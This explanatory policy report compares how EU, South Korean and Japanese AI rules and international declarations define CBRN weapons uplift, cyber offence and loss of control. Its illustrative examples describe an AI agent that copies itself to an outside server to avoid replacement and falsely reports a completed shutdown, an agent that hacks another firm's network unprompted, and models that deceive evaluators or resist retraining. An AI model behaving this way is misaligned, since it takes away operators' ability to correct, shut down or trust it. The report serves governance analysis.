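# How EU, South Korean and Japanese Frontier AI Rules Name Loss of Control, Weapons and Cyberattack Risks

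## The three hazards and the rules compared

The European Union, South Korea and Japan each have laws or official guidance that cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the worry about these models concerns three hazards: humans losing control of an AI system, a model helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and a model helping someone attack computer systems. The EU defines all three in one list, in a code of practice that developers may choose to sign. In South Korea and Japan, the relevant provisions are spread across statutes, a cabinet plan, ministerial notices and guidelines. These texts differ in legal force and in how directly they mention the hazards.

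### The hazards

The core of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazard is uplift, which is extra ability to do harm beyond what other available means would provide. For example, a person with some laboratory training might follow published papers to grow a dangerous pathogen, but find that the cultures keep dying. A model that finds the mistake and suggests a remedy gives that person uplift. A model adds little uplift if it only repeats what any library holds, but it may add a lot if it replaces an experienced colleague at the bench. Some official texts use the term CBRNE, which adds explosives.

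Cyber offence is the use of a model to find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them, or to help someone do so. A criminal group might use a model to find an unreported flaw in the software that holds a hospital's patient records and write a program to exploit it. The group could then lock the records and demand a ransom. Defenders want the same skill. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), wants ministries to use highly capable frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in the government's critical systems. A rule on cyber offence therefore cannot treat skill at finding flaws as the harm in itself.

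Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers and later decides to replace it. The agent works out that replacement would end its task. Without being told to, it copies itself to a rented machine outside the company and reports that the shutdown went as planned.

The weapons and cyberattack hazards involve misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. In a loss of control, the system acts against its operators' wishes, and every human involved may mean well. To guard against misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch accounts for suspicious activity and prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone needs in order to run a copy). Those measures do much less against loss of control, because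 a trained refusal only helps if training worked as intended. Misuse tests measure how much a model can do for a malicious user, while loss-of-control tests also have to find out what the model tends to do when left alone and whether it behaves differently once it recognises a test.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reflects this split. It lists "offensive cyber capabilities" and CBRN capabilities among the things a model can do. It puts misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to goal modification in a separate list of "propensities", or things a model is inclined to do. The split isn't perfectly clean, since the code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a capability.

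An incident can be both a cyberattack and a loss of control, as when a company tells an agent to test the company's own defences and the agent breaks into another firm's network on its own initiative. But an attack described as "autonomous" does not necessarily involve a loss of control. Japan's Cabinet Office warns of agents that autonomously discover vulnerabilities, construct attack procedures and carry them out. The warning describes attacks that need little human help, but does not specify whether a human ordered them, so it would be a stretch to count it as a statement about loss of control.

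### The texts and their rank

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, binds every company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its duties for such models took effect on 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is voluntary. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, covers "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, signing the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to it as compliance with the Act. However, the Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta said it wouldn't, is still bound by the Act and has to prove compliance some other way. Signatories must always assess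 four specified systemic risks, which are the three hazards plus harmful manipulation. The voluntary Code contains the full definitions of these risks, while the Act defines systemic risk in general terms such as public health, safety and fundamental rights.

South Korea's rules have four levels, in this order: the Act, the enforcement decree, notices and guidelines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of drafts from September 2025. The Act, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The amended version, No. 21311, was promulgated on 20 January 2026 and has the safety duty in Article 32, according to the English article list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). Parts of that amendment applied from 22 January. The rest was due to follow on 21 July, together with an amended decree,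 according to a law firm's client note, Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The Act and the decree bind companies, and a safety notice spelling out how to comply with Article 32 would also bind them. That notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, judging by a software industry association's comment to the ministry, BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), which asked the government to hold the notice back until a review of the Act is finished. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the guidelines as "interpretive rather than legally binding".

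Two Korean categories have confusingly similar names. High-performance AI is subject to the Article 32 safety duties and comes closest to the EU's models with systemic risk. High-impact AI covers systems in sensitive sectors such as health, hiring and energy, whatever the size of the model, so a hiring tool built on a small model can qualify. It is subject to separate duties under Article 34.

The Korean rules may soon change. Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to a Korean news report (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate separate regime for dangerous models. They have an incentive to exaggerate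 the gap their bill would fill, but their complaint shows that some legislators find the existing wording too general.

Japan's highest-level AI text is its AI Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), under which the Cabinet adopts an AI Basic Plan. The first plan dates from 23 December 2025, and MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported that the Cabinet approved the second on 14 July 2026. A Basic Plan commits the government, not developers. The OECD's catalogue entry *AI Basic Plan* (2026) describes the first plan as a framework for measures that the government will implement, and each measure in the second ends with the names of the ministries responsible. Companies get guidance from national guidelines of 19 December 2025, ministries' own guidelines, and guides on evaluating AI systems from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). The J-AISI guides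 are voluntary, and Japan's Cabinet Office describes the whole approach as encouraging businesses and citizens to take "voluntary and proactive steps". The English version of the second plan is a provisional translation that refers readers to the Japanese for accuracy, so it can't settle fine points of wording on its own.

### Training compute

The EU and South Korea both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to help decide which models face heavier duties. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and South Korea's is 10^26. Running 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about twelve days and South Korea's in about four months. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but stay below the South Korean threshold. South Korea's law also sets conditions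 on the technology and the risk, so exceeding its compute threshold is not enough for a model to face the heavier duties.

Training compute is a stand-in for general capability. It doesn't show whether a model has knowledge of virology or can break into a network, so it matters which hazards a developer must then look for.

### Four grades of naming

A legal text can treat a hazard in four ways. The table gives one invented clause for each, and the hazard to look for in every row is help with CBRN weapons.

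| Grade | What the text does | Invented clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined and mandatory | States what the hazard is and requires an assessment of it | "Weapons risk means the risk that a model helps a person make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers shall assess weapons risk before release." |
| Listed as an example | Mentions the hazard as one illustration among others | "Developers should consider serious risks, such as help with biological weapons." |
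| Indirect wording | Uses general language that could cover the hazard | "Developers shall reduce risks to human life and bodily safety." |
| Absent | Contains nothing that reaches the hazard | "Developers shall label images that a model has generated." (the text's only duty) |

A developer has more choice when a clause names a hazard as an example than when it includes the hazard in a definition. A company that skips the weapons assessment breaks the rule if weapons are part of the definition, but if they are only an example, it could answer that it considered serious risks and judged others more pressing.

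Indirect wording causes the most argument, and it covers the three hazards unevenly. A duty to reduce risks to life and bodily safety clearly covers a released pathogen. It also covers a cyberattack that shuts down an intensive-care ward, but it covers the theft of bank records only if the clause also protects rights such as property or privacy. Loss of control fits worst because the clause is about injury to people, while loss of control is a condition of the system that can exist before anyone is hurt. The server agent that copied itself to a rented machine has injured nobody so far, and its developer could argue in good faith that the duty does not yet apply.

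South Korea's draft safety notice defines risk as the possibility and severity of harm to life, bodily safety or basic rights. BSA objects that companies cannot tell whether harm to the "body" has to be physical, and points out that basic rights in the Korean constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy and property. BSA represents companies that would have to comply and wants a narrower duty, but the wording supports its objection, because the definition could cover almost any hazard and doesn't single out a specific one.

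Absence is different in kind, because no quotation can prove it. Only a reading of the whole text can.

The grade also does not measure legal force. The EU's Code defines the three hazards in full, but the measures it calls "mandatory" bind only companies that have signed it. South Korea's law is binding, but its wording is indirect. The conditions for its safety duties include a risk of broad and serious effects on life, bodily safety and fundamental rights. A developer needs to know both how precisely each text names the hazards and whether the text binds it.

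### Why a keyword search misleads

The obvious shortcut is to search each text for "nuclear", "control" and "security". All three words turn up, often in passages about something else.

In an AI rule, "nuclear" may refer to power stations. Baker Botts reports that South Korea's draft guideline on high-impact AI lists nuclear as a sector, along with energy, drinking water, healthcare and recruitment. The entry covers AI used in the nuclear industry, where a fault could be dangerous, and not chatbots that help someone obtain weapons material.

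"Control" also has other meanings. One of the Korean bills that 안 describes would make public bodies control access rights when they use AI, an ordinary IT security measure that governs who may log in to which systems. Japan's second plan lists "AI control functions" alongside tools for recognising AI-generated content, in a measure against disinformation. The EU's Code, which defines loss of control, also uses the word for control exercised by a model when it lists the capability "to control physical systems".

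In these rules, "security" often means protecting the AI system from people rather than protecting people from the system. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must ensure the cyber and physical security of those models. The Code even describes a type of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to one million euros to spend. The two kinds of protection are connected, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and misuse it. But a developer could guard the weights perfectly and never test whether paying customers can use the model to attack a hospital. Translation adds to the ambiguity, because English uses "security" for both 보안, the Korean word for the security of systems and information, and 안보, the word for national security.

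A keyword search can also miss relevant passages, such as one that describes loss of control as systems resisting shutdown or evading human oversight, without using the word "control". Sometimes the search finds a passage that names the hazard but is addressed to someone other than the developer. Japan's second plan mentions "CBRNE terrorism" in a measure that it assigns to the Cabinet Secretariat, the National Police Agency and the communications ministry, with no requirements for the company that trained the model.

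## What earlier international statements already named

By the end of May 2024, the EU, South Korea and Japan had each endorsed international texts on frontier AI, which together name loss of control, weapons and cyberattack risks. None of the three had an AI law in force yet. The texts are voluntary or declaratory, so no regulator can fine a developer under them, but they are good evidence of what each government had already acknowledged in public.

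Four texts matter most. In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 (a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part) produced the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which builds on a set of Guiding Principles. A few days later, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit (2023) in England. South Korea and the UK co-chaired the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. Leaders adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* on 21 May, and ministers adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* the next day.

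| Text | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima Code | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks", such as lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "Offensive cyber capabilities", such as "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
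| Bletchley Declaration | No mention of weapons; "biotechnology" is a domain of special concern | "Cybersecurity" is a domain of special concern | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Seoul Declaration | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Help for non-state actors with "chemical or biological weapons, as well as their means of delivery" | Nothing | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by "autonomous replication and adaptation" |

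### Differences in the wording

The Hiroshima Code has the widest wording on weapons. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and any kind of user, since it mentions non-state actors only as an example. The Seoul ministers wrote about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. Their wording would not cover a model that helped a terrorist group build a radiological device or helped a government weapons laboratory, while the Hiroshima wording would cover both. The ministers did cite UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which also deals with nuclear weapons, but only in a sentence about states' existing legal obligations.

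The Seoul wording is closer to the idea of uplift, though, because the ministers were concerned about a model that can "meaningfully assist" someone, judged "in context and without appropriate mitigations".

At Bletchley, governments said they were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They had just referred to "intentional misuse", so the sentence can fairly be read as covering hacking and engineered pathogens, but it is harder to read it as covering nerve agents or nuclear material.

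Only the Hiroshima Code explicitly names cyber offence. It acknowledges that the same capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and might therefore belong in a system. The Seoul ministers mentioned "malicious adversarial attacks", but they meant attacks on the model rather than attacks carried out with it.

The texts differ most on loss of control. The Hiroshima Code covers the server agent's copying of itself but not its false report that it had shut down, because the Code doesn't mention evasion of human oversight. The Seoul Ministerial Statement covers both, since its examples of evasion include "manipulation and deception" as well as replication. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "issues of control" is broad enough to cover both, but too general for a tester to know what to look for.

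The Seoul wording is also usefully narrower, because it covers only replication "without explicit human approval or permission". An agent that backs itself up because an operator told it to would not count. The Hiroshima entry has no such limit, so read literally it would cover a developer who deliberately uses a large model to train a smaller one, which is an ordinary engineering technique.

Under the Hiroshima Code, developers should share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The Code builds on the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that uses "AI actors" to mean the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate AI, so the phrase does not refer to AI systems evading control.

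### What the texts ask developers to do

The Hiroshima Code is the only one of the four that gives developers a list of hazards to consider in testing. When designing tests, developers "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". "Devote attention" is weaker than "assess", and "as appropriate" lets developers decide when a risk deserves attention. Developers also commit to work with others "to assess and adopt mitigation measures to address these risks", but "assess" may refer here to the measures rather than the risks.

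The Hiroshima Code is firmer in the surrounding text, where developers should "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks", test at several checkpoints, particularly before release, and publish details of their safety and security evaluations. A developer that followed the code in good faith would probably test a frontier model for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but another could cite the phrase "as appropriate" to justify skipping those tests.

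The Bletchley Declaration asks for less. In it, governments expressed concern about the hazards and encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". They also affirmed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not specify a test for any hazard.

The Seoul ministers recognised that severe risks could come from the capabilities they described, and added that assessing a model "may involve" measuring those capabilities. Most of the work they announced was for governments. They recognised their own role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their jurisdictions. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit,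 in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release issued as the summit closed, listed these thresholds first among the results and gave biological and chemical weapons as the example.

The text that best describes loss of control places almost no demands on developers, and the most demanding text describes only one part of that hazard.

### Who endorsed them

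The EU and Japan both endorsed all four texts. In a leaders' statement, the G7 (2023) "welcome" the Hiroshima principles and Code and promise to review them. The European Commission published the Code on 30 October as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The EU and Japan also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the two Seoul texts.

South Korea endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and both Seoul texts but did not adopt the Hiroshima Code, because it is not in the G7. One of its two weaker links to the Code is the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists South Korea as a member and calls the group a "voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the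 process. At the launch, Japan's prime minister went further and said that members would work to implement the principles and the Code, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. That was the host's description, and it is not evidence that each member had accepted every provision of the Code.

The Seoul Declaration is the stronger link between South Korea and the risks listed in the Hiroshima Code, even though the declaration itself names no hazard. South Korea and the other signatories wrote that they "continue to focus on supporting the operationalisation" of the Code. A government that supports putting the Code into practice can hardly reject its central list of risks.

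South Korea directly endorsed wording on chemical and biological weapons, evading human oversight and autonomous replication. On cyber offence, it directly endorsed only Bletchley's concern about "cybersecurity". It backed the phrase "offensive cyber capabilities" and wording on radiological and nuclear weapons only indirectly, by supporting a code that others wrote.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

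Later statements are mostly vaguer, especially about loss of control. The New Delhi Declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) names none of the three hazards. Its closest wording is that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The EU, Japan and South Korea all endorsed it, along with 88 other countries, including Russia and Iran, which had not endorsed the earlier texts. A group that large probably had trouble agreeing on anything specific.

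The G7 digital ministers were more specific in Paris on 29 May 2026. They recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for "malicious cyber activities and the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". Unlike the Hiroshima list, their declaration does not include "nuclear" among these capabilities or mention self-replication. Its closest reference to loss of control is to risks from "design flaws". The ministers did not explain either omission. South Korea attended only as an invited country, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, so the declaration adds nothing to South Korea's record.

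In June, South Korea supported the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information because of "recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". The statement doesn't mention CBRN weapons or loss of control, but that means little because its subject is the world economy. The request shows that cyber risk from frontier models had become a concern for finance ministries.

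The Hiroshima Code is still in use. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the voluntary framework companies use to report how they apply the Code. The framework doesn't necessarily hold companies to the Code's list of hazards. Companies answer the first question in the original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, by describing how they themselves define and classify AI risks, which they could do without mentioning weapons.

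The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan that is also general. It consists of workshops, training and information sharing, and names none of the hazards. The only Korean participant with a project in it is a preparatory school, which plans to compare the reporting framework with how schools govern AI.

The EU, Japan and South Korea all belong to a network of government AI safety institutes. Its founding document, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), refers to the risks of advanced AI without naming any. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced.

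Its first guidance followed in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives "assessing the cyber misuse risk of an AI model" as one possible reason to run a test. It leaves out human uplift studies and tests of a model's propensities, which matter a great deal for the other hazards. These omissions are reasonable in guidance about automated scoring and don't imply that the hazards are unimportant. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a report on the network's meeting in Seoul, says that further guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

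### What an omission can show

If a government endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement before adopting its own rules on frontier models, any omission of biological weapons from those rules can't be due to ignorance. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, so only the Hiroshima and Bletchley texts could have influenced it. They evidently did, since recital 110 of the Act reuses phrases from both. South Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 and Japan's passed its AI Act in May 2025, when all four texts were available.

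Even if lawmakers knew about a hazard, they may not have decided to exclude it. The demands of legal drafting are often enough to explain the omission. A summit declaration can refer to "issues of control" because nobody has to enforce it, but a law with penalties needs terms that a regulator and a company can apply to a real model. Drafters may also prefer general wording that will not go out of date and leave the particulars to a decree or notice, so a hazard's absence from the statute means little until someone has read those texts too.

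Sometimes different officials handle international statements and domestic policy. In Japan, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications handles much of the Hiroshima Process, while the Cabinet Office produces the AI Basic Plan. The separation is far from complete. The minister for AI strategy spoke at the Friends Group's meeting in March 2026, according to the communications ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). This explanation works even less well for South Korea. Its science minister spoke at the Seoul ministers' session, as a photograph in the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) shows, and the science ministry also writes the country's AI rules.

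A text may also leave out a hazard because it has a different purpose, such as promoting investment or labelling AI-generated images. At Bletchley, governments recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and the Hiroshima Code lets each jurisdiction implement it in its own way, so a government that leaves a hazard out of its law has not broken a promise. The strongest point on the other side is that the Seoul ministers recognised that setting up frameworks for frontier risks was their own job.

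An omission from a domestic text is the strongest evidence of a deliberate choice when the text has the same purpose as the earlier statement. If officials list risks for developers to test and include discrimination and disinformation from the Hiroshima list but not CBRN weapons, they probably chose to leave those weapons out. The omission is much weaker evidence if they write only one general sentence about protecting life and safety. The earlier endorsements can even help interpret that sentence, because a developer could hardly argue that its government had never foreseen the danger of help with biological weapons.

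## How the EU's law and code word each hazard

The EU's AI Act describes the three hazards only in its preamble, and the articles that bind developers use general wording. A developer that has not signed the Code of Practice must therefore use that wording, with the preamble as a guide, to work out which hazards to assess.

### The binding articles

Article 55 sets out the main duties for the most capable models. They fall on "providers", roughly the companies that develop models and put them on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, lists four duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

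Nothing in the article mentions attacks carried out with a model, weapons, or humans losing control, so everything depends on what counts as a systemic risk. The definition, in Article 3(65), has three conditions, as the European Commission's *Article 3* shows:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) explains that these capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.
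- It has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through the many companies that build products on one model.

The articles therefore cover all three hazards only indirectly. As with other general clauses, loss of control fits worst, because the definition depends on impact and effects.

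The first condition is the most awkward because it compares against the most advanced models, which keep improving. Suppose only the best models can guide an amateur through writing ransomware, but a year later cheap models can do it too. On a strict reading, the risk is then no longer specific to the most advanced capabilities, so it stops being systemic although it is no less dangerous. A looser reading would require only that the risk increase as models become more capable. The preamble somewhat supports this reading, since it describes systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach".

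### What the preamble adds

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the numbered paragraphs before the law's articles, mentions all three hazards. It refers to "unintended issues of control" over models that don't follow human intent, to CBRN risks such as making weapons easier to develop or obtain, and to "offensive cyber capabilities". It lists self-replication and interference with critical infrastructure separately.

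The recital first lists effects that systemic risks "include", such as major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. It mentions the three hazards later, in a sentence about what "international approaches have so far identified". The legislators were reporting other people's concerns, not directly declaring the hazards to be systemic risks. But that sentence begins with "In particular", so it is natural to read the hazards as examples of systemic risk.

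*Recitals*, an unofficial guide to the Act, explains that recitals impose no obligations of their own, but that courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. If a provider argued that "public security" had nothing to do with nerve agents, the regulator could point to recital 110 and would probably win. But to penalise the provider, the regulator would have to show a breach of Article 55, which requires that the risk meet the conditions in the definition.

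The Commission, which enforces these duties, seems confident that the Act covers at least two of the hazards. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* quotes the Commission's press release on the Code, which gives chemical and biological weapons and "loss of control over the model" as examples of systemic risks that providers must assess. The quoted passage doesn't mention cyberattacks. A press release doesn't bind a court, but this one gives providers notice of both hazards.

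### Types and sources of risk in the Code

Appendix 1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter turns this general wording into lists. Appendix 1.1 repeats the Act's five areas of harm as "types" of risk: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It adds examples such as major accidents, threats to privacy and damage to democratic processes.

Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances" and other factors, meaning the model's set-up and surroundings, as sources of risk. The affordances include access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. A model that can write working attack code poses a limited risk if a few researchers use it on an isolated computer, but a much greater one if anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and connect it to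 the internet.

Several of the sources relate to loss of control without using the phrase. One is "self-reasoning", which Samwald and colleagues say includes a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated". Others are the abilities to operate autonomously, replicate and automate AI research. None of these is a risk in itself. The drafters said this about capabilities in the second draft of the Code, and added that many of them are important for beneficial uses.

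Signatories must treat the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4 as systemic risks of their model. To identify others, they list possible risks from the five types and keep those that meet the Act's definition. The wording of the four entries is therefore the most important part of the appendix.

The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is "the minimum required". The same presumably applies to "includes", so examples that follow either word are compulsory, while those that follow "e.g." are only illustrations.

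### The CBRN entry

The first entry covers "risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". The word "enabling" means someone else causes the harm with the model's help. That person need not be malicious, because the entry also covers accidents. For example, a well-meaning laboratory might follow a model's advice on modifying a virus and then accidentally release it.

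The next sentence contains the compulsory minimum and describes two forms of uplift. The first is "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", as when a model helps an amateur grow a pathogen. The second is "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", as when a model helps a trained virologist make a pathogen spread more easily. A developer that tested only whether its model helps beginners would miss the second form.

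The entry covers every stage from design to use, and "materials" as well as weapons. Advice on stealing a radioactive source from a hospital would count even if the thief had not yet planned a device. The entry applies to malicious actors of any kind, including state weapons programmes and terrorist groups. It does not cover conventional explosives, although the phrase "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" in Appendix 1.3's list of capabilities might include them.

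The entry sets no minimum number of victims. "Significantly" describes how much the model helps, but the drafters did not quantify it or specify what the developer should compare the model with. How much the model helps depends on whether it is compared with a search engine, a textbook or an older chatbot. When the meaning is in doubt, signatories must interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A model that made it slightly easier to misuse a household chemical would probably not qualify.

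### The cyber offence entry

The cyber entry is narrower, because it covers only "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". An attack seems to have to be both large-scale and sophisticated to qualify, which would exclude a crude phishing campaign that reached millions of people and a sophisticated intrusion into one small firm.

An attack on a single hospital is a borderline case because a hospital's systems are critical, but the entry's grammar suggests that even attacks on critical systems must be large-scale to count. This matters less than it might seem, because developers have to assess what the model enables, and a program that can break into one hospital can often break into hundreds that use the same software. The entry also lists "attack scaling" as an example.

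The other examples are finding vulnerabilities automatically, generating exploits (programs that take advantage of those vulnerabilities) and operational use. A drafting change weakened all four examples. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they followed "This includes", and that draft defined "including" similarly, so they were arguably a compulsory minimum. In the final text they follow "e.g.", and the minimum is now lower barriers for malicious actors or greater impact, the same two effects as in the CBRN entry. A signatory can no longer satisfy the entry just by covering the four examples, but it can more easily justify leaving one out.

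The cyber offence entry, like the CBRN entry, covers help that a model gives to someone else. An agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative fits the loss-of-control entry better, because it hasn't enabled anyone to do anything.

### The loss-of-control entry

The loss-of-control entry covers the danger of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The model's own behaviour usually causes this loss, and the entry mentions no malicious person.

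The three verbs are alternatives, so losing any one ability is enough to count as loss of control. For example, operators who can still switch a model off have lost the ability to modify it if it behaves well during retraining and then returns to its old aims. "Reliably" sets a high standard for human control, since a shutdown command that works nine times out of ten is not reliable. Read literally, though, the definition would also cover a chatbot that sometimes ignores an instruction to answer in French.

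Only the Act's definition of systemic risk excludes trivial cases like that one. The other three entries each contain a word such as "significantly" or "large-scale", but the loss-of-control entry has no threshold. It also doesn't mention injury. The second draft tied the hazard to "threats to public safety" or to other systemic risks, but the final entry doesn't. The server agent that copied itself to a rented machine would therefore count before it hurt anyone, which is an advantage over wording about life and safety.

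The word "humans" is less clear, because the entry doesn't specify which humans. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut down other people's copies, but each copy still has someone in charge of it. The causes listed in the entry suggest that the drafters were instead thinking of things a model itself does or is inclined to do. They include deception, power-seeking, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and building or improving AI systems autonomously.

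The entry introduces the causes with "may emerge from", so a signatory doesn't have to find any particular one. It omits evasion of human oversight, which the second draft listed. "Deception" probably covers much of the same behavior. The third draft defined deception to include a model that notices it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms. Evading oversight also remains in Appendix 1.3's list of capabilities.

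The Code's security rules also cover loss of control, since they require developers to treat their own models as possible insider threats. The glossary defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by people, "AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. One example is a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage.

### The manipulation entry

The fourth specified risk, harmful manipulation, covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The targets must be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so a model that manipulated one finance minister could qualify. Of the four entries, only this one mentions fundamental rights.

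### How the list changed between drafts

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote three drafts before the final text. CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation and some version of loss of control stayed on the compulsory list throughout, while harms to fundamental rights moved to a lower tier.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
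| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of "loss of human oversight" | No separate entry | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory if illegal and large-scale | Optional | An example to consider |
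| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | To be considered | Optional | An example to consider |

The first draft listed six risks, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another firm's summary, Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code*, describes the draft's loss of control risk as the "inability to control powerful autonomous" models. The draft listed automated AI research separately because it could speed up AI development and make it unpredictable. In its consultation form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the EU AI Office asked which other risks deserved priority and how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

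In December 2024, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to five. It merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight" and narrowed discrimination to large-scale illegal discrimination. It also created a second tier of risks that signatories only had to consider, including invasions of privacy and sexual abuse images.

The drafters said they looked for risks that could cause harm quickly, be hard to reverse, or let a few people do a great deal of damage. They also considered whether major international frameworks, such as the Hiroshima Code, recognised the risk, and whether a model's developer could assess it. CBRN weapons fit all of these criteria well. Discrimination fits several of them less well, because it often builds up slowly and depends on how a bank or an employer uses the model.

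In a note in the same draft, the AI Office pointed out that all providers must interpret "systemic risk" in the same way, whether or not they sign the Code, so the list "might ultimately be better placed" in official guidelines. The final version kept the list in the Code. Moving it to the guidelines would have made it much clearer to non-signatories which hazards the Commission expected them to assess.

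The code's third draft, in March 2025, removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reproduces the draft's optional list, which includes major accidents and risks to privacy, animal welfare and financial stability.

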